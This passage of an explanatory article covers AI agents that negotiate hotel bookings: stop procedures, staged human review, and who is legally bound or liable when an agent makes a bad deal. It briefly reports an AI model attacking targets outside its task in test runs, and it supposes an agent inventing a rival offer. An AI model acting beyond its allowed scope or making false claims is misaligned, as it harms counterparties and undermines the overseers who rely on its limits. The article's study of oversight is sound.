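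Stopping the agent also doesn't withdraw its offers. If the overseer pauses it just after it offers $940, the hotel can still accept. Every offer should have an expiry time, and the stop procedure should send withdrawals and revoke the agent's permission to pay. The payment service has to enforce the revocation, so it works even if the agent's software keeps running.

Clear limits reduce how often anyone has to stop the agent. Financial Express reports that Astra carried out a full simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of AISI's test runs, often after noting the task's limits in its reasoning. The rate fell substantially when the researchers told it that anything they hadn't listed was out of scope. A client could similarly instruct a negotiation agent in writing to agree only to the listed terms and ask about any others.

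If a company makes more deals than its staff can check, it may have other models check them. AISI's leadership raised the same problem about AI research in a November letter to the prime minister. According to Inc. Russia, the leadership warned that mistakes the checking models miss could carry over into later models. A purchasing company can rely less on model reviewers by putting automatic stops on every deal and having people check the unusual deals and a random sample of the rest.

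The company can also give the agent more freedom gradually. It might require human approval for every deal at first, then check only a sample once reviewers have examined 300 random deals and found none bad, which suggests that fewer than about 1% of the agent's deals are bad. That result applies only to the agent they tested. Zhang and colleagues found that each model kept its own bargaining style across different counterparts, so if the company switches models, it should return to closer checks.

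## Who is bound and who is liable when the agent makes a bad deal?

If nobody stops a bad booking in time, it will usually bind the client. The client may have a claim against the companies that built the agent, but their contracts often let the client recover little of the loss.

Much of this is unsettled, and contract law differs between countries. According to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, who pays when an agent accepts the wrong terms is still an open question. Existing rules allow only an informed guess at what a court would decide about the hotel booking.

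### When does software bind the person who uses it?

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else. Software isn't a person, so lawmakers have treated it as a tool. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute for US states, two pieces of software can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the act's official comments, the intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters foresaw software that learns and rewrites its own instructions, and left courts room to take account of it.

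The United Nations commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone doesn't change this. The accompanying guide lists factors for identifying this person, such as who controls the system's settings and who benefits. The traveller set the price ceiling and gets the room, so the booking is probably the traveller's act even though another company runs the software.

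The model law also contains an exception that countries may leave out. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the hotel's sales agent offered the $1,050 package for $10.50 and the client's agent accepted, the hotel could probably refuse to honour the price, because anyone would notice the misplaced decimal point.

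### The agent pays $1,040

If the client's agent accepts $1,040 and the commitment check fails to block the payment, the contract very probably stands. The hotel lists the package at $1,050, so the price gives it no reason to suspect a mistake, and the exception wouldn't apply.

Keeping the ceiling secret protects the client during the bargaining but weakens their legal position afterwards, because the hotel can truthfully say it didn't know about the limit. The client would have a better argument if the hotel had seen the $1,000 figure, for example in a payment mandate it processed.

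When both sides use software, it isn't obvious whether one side knows that the other has made a mistake. The hotel's agent might have estimated from earlier offers that the client's ceiling was $1,000 and stored this in its opponent model. If no employee has read the estimate, the hotel may or may not count as knowing that $1,040 is a mistake. While drafting the model law, UNCITRAL considered a rule on a user's state of mind. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it, but UNCITRAL eventually left the question to judges.

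The client could instead claim against a company that promised to enforce the limit, such as the agent's developer or the wallet provider. The loss may be only $40, since the client received a package worth $1,000 to them. The client could ask for more because the hotel would have accepted $910, but would have to prove that a working agent would have got a lower price.

### The agent accepts terms that it misread

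In the breakfast example, the hotel wrote "I could do 950 if breakfast is separate" and the parser dropped the condition. If the agent replies "We accept", the client owes $950 for the room and $60 for breakfast.

UETA has a rule for errors, which Arizona has enacted as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software can undo it if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. Under the model text, they must also report the mistake promptly, return or destroy what they received as the other party instructs, and not have benefited from it. A traveller who typed "2 rooms" instead of "1 room" into a hotel's booking bot could cancel the second room if the bot had no confirmation screen.

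The traveller wouldn't have this right if their own agent had ordered the second room, because the rule covers only mistakes made by people. Clients can therefore lose this protection by delegating a booking to software.

UETA's special rule also covers only errors that occur in transmission. The hotel's message arrived intact and the agent misread it, so the ordinary law of mistake applies. In the US, the client's chances of getting out of the contract depend largely on whether the client bore the risk of the mistake and whether the hotel had reason to know of it. A court could well decide that people who let software read their messages bear the risk that it misreads them. Since "We accept" gave the hotel no reason to suspect a mistake, the contract probably stands.

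The result could have been different if the agent had written "We accept $950 with breakfast included." The hotel would then have had reason to notice the misunderstanding, and a court might find that the two sides never agreed on the same terms. An agent that restates the full terms before accepting is less likely to make a mistake, and its client is in a better position if it does.

Companies that trade with each other regularly can settle this in advance, for example by agreeing that no booking is binding until both agents have confirmed the same total, dates and cancellation terms. UNCITRAL's guide encourages such agreements and gives the example of algorithmic trading platforms whose rules provide for reversing erroneous transactions.

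If the contract stands, the client could claim the extra cost from the developer. The client would need the hotel's original message and the parsed offer to prove that the parser caused the loss.

### The agent invents a rival offer

A false claim by the agent gives the hotel grounds for complaint against the client. Suppose the agent writes that another hotel has offered $880, and the hotel lowers its price from $955 to $925. The agent's generator may have invented the offer without any instruction to lie.

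The best-known ruling on a false statement by a company's AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of the same site, didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

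The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 paid for the flights and the C$979.48 they would have cost at the reduced fare. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. To assess carelessness, the tribunal had to decide whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not what the chatbot knew or intended. On this test, a company would look careless if its planner told the generator to "use leverage" without giving it any true facts to use.

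The hotel's claim would still be weaker than Moffatt's. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, whereas the hotel and the client are bargaining against each other. A court might also expect experienced sales staff to doubt a buyer's claims about rival offers. The hotel may do better by trying to cancel the booking, and the client would lose the room if it succeeded. Many legal systems allow cancellation when an important false statement led a party to agree.

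Under UNCITRAL's model law, using an automated system wouldn't by itself excuse the client from the consequences of breaking a legal rule. If the client had to compensate the hotel, they could try to recover the money from the agent's developer.

### One agent, several suppliers

A modular agent may combine parts from several companies. Suppose a travel app uses one company's language model, a second company's memory service and a third company's wallet. If the agent pays $1,040, each of them may have a plausible defence:

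| Company | What it may have got wrong | What it could reply |
|---|---|---|
| App developer | Its commitment check let the payment through | The check used the ceiling that memory returned |
| Model provider | Its model accepted a price that was too high | The price was within the limit in the prompt |
| Memory service | It returned an old ceiling of $1,100 | It returned what the app had stored |
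| Wallet provider | It approved the payment | The mandate it received allowed $1,100 |

The client probably has contracts only with the app developer and the wallet provider. The developer has separate contracts with its suppliers, and UNCITRAL's guide leaves claims against such providers to other law.

Those contracts may leave most of the loss with the customer. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that a major AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the app developer has accepted such terms, it may have to bear losses that the model caused, or try to pass them on to the traveller through its own terms. Consumer law may limit those terms.

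Other contracts cap what a supplier has to pay. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability After Mobley v. Workday* describes a customer whose vendor has capped its own liability and given weak warranties. This customer may also have to compensate the vendor for certain third-party claims. If the memory service capped its liability at a month's fee of $20, the app developer could recover at most half of a $40 loss from the service.

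Customers will probably look for ways around these caps. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), Mayer Brown, another law firm, imagines an agent that should buy 10 chairs at $100 each but instead buys one chair 1,000 times. The bill would be $100,000 instead of $1,000, and the customer might argue that the provider was grossly negligent and so can't rely on its cap. Mayer Brown also expects claims over updates that make an agent less accurate. These are predictions about what customers will argue, and courts may reject those arguments.

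Moffatt needed only a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had written, but proof is harder to get when each company keeps its own logs. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that the parties may not have access to information about a system's design and operation, particularly when a third party provides the system. In the hotel example, the client may need the memory provider's records to show that memory returned $1,100.

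A company that is a party to the case also takes a risk by withholding records. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal assumed that any such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. An app developer should still use its contracts to secure access to its suppliers' logs before there is a dispute.

Small losses may never reach a court. Moffatt paid C$125 in tribunal fees. Air Canada had to reimburse him, but few clients would risk that sum to recover $40.

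How developers divide an agent can also affect who is responsible for what it does. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose AI agent logs into customers' Amazon accounts and places orders for them. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon's site while the case continued, but the order was put on hold during Perplexity's appeal and never took effect. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on August 4. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person" and found that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's servers.

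The court relied partly on Comet's design, which sent screen information and instructions through the user's device instead of connecting Perplexity's servers directly to Amazon's. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers. The ruling was about computer-access laws, so it doesn't settle whether a purchase by an agent binds the user. It also leaves room for claims under a website's terms, so a traveller could still face a claim if their agent books on a site that bans bots.

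A supplier's liability may also depend on its role. In the Mobley case, job applicants claim that Workday's hiring software discriminated against them. The court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had delegated the work of screening and recommending candidates to its software. By analogy, a company whose planner chooses deals may be more exposed to liability than one that only stores records. But the case is ongoing and concerns employment discrimination, so it offers a hotel client little direct help.

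### Can the client use product liability law?

Product liability law can allow a claim against a manufacturer without a contract or proof of carelessness, which would help a client who has no contract with the company that made the faulty module. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

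The directive compensates people for death and injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but it won't cover an overpriced hotel room. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, list pure economic loss among the harms that don't create liability by themselves. US product liability law generally has a similar limit, so the client would have to rely mainly on contract and consumer law.

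The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026, wouldn't fill this gap either. According to Dickinson Wright, companies that build or run AI agents could face civil and criminal liability under the bill when those agents hack something, which doesn't include accepting a bad price.

### What rules should a negotiating agent follow?

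Since 1999, UETA has addressed who is bound when an agent makes a deal. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make deals for people "simply don't exist yet". That seems too strong about who is bound, but it is fairer about what an agent, or the company behind it, owes the client.

The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 18, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic has asked law firms for advice on this. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* relays that two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said it wanted to learn how lawyers represent a client in negotiations while respecting fair outcomes. Anthropic is also considering how far an agent should trust other AI systems. It declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*,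 a Swedish account of the report.

Anthropic has reportedly explored the idea of a signed document stating the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid compares it to a power of attorney. Such a document could help with the hotel booking if the hotel saw it before agreeing. If it barred the agent from accepting non-refundable rooms, the hotel would have reason to know that the agent had accepted its saver rate by mistake.

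Including the $1,000 ceiling would protect the client from overspending in the same way, but it would reveal the limit during bargaining. It would make more sense to list the required terms, keep the price limit private, and state that no deal is binding until the client's wallet approves the total. The hotel may refuse to hold a room on those conditions.

A signed task doesn't specify how well the agent has to perform it. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers, writing about their book-trading experiment, pointed to the rules for human representatives. US stockbrokers, for example, must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

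A developer can run such tests before release, but a best-price duty is harder to apply to a single booking. Stockbrokers trade in markets with published prices, whereas the hotel's $910 floor is private, so a client who paid $940 would struggle to prove that the agent had breached the duty.

Lawyers are also drafting standard contract terms. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. A companion text for business contracts, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), was still a working draft in May 2026 that the institute had not approved.
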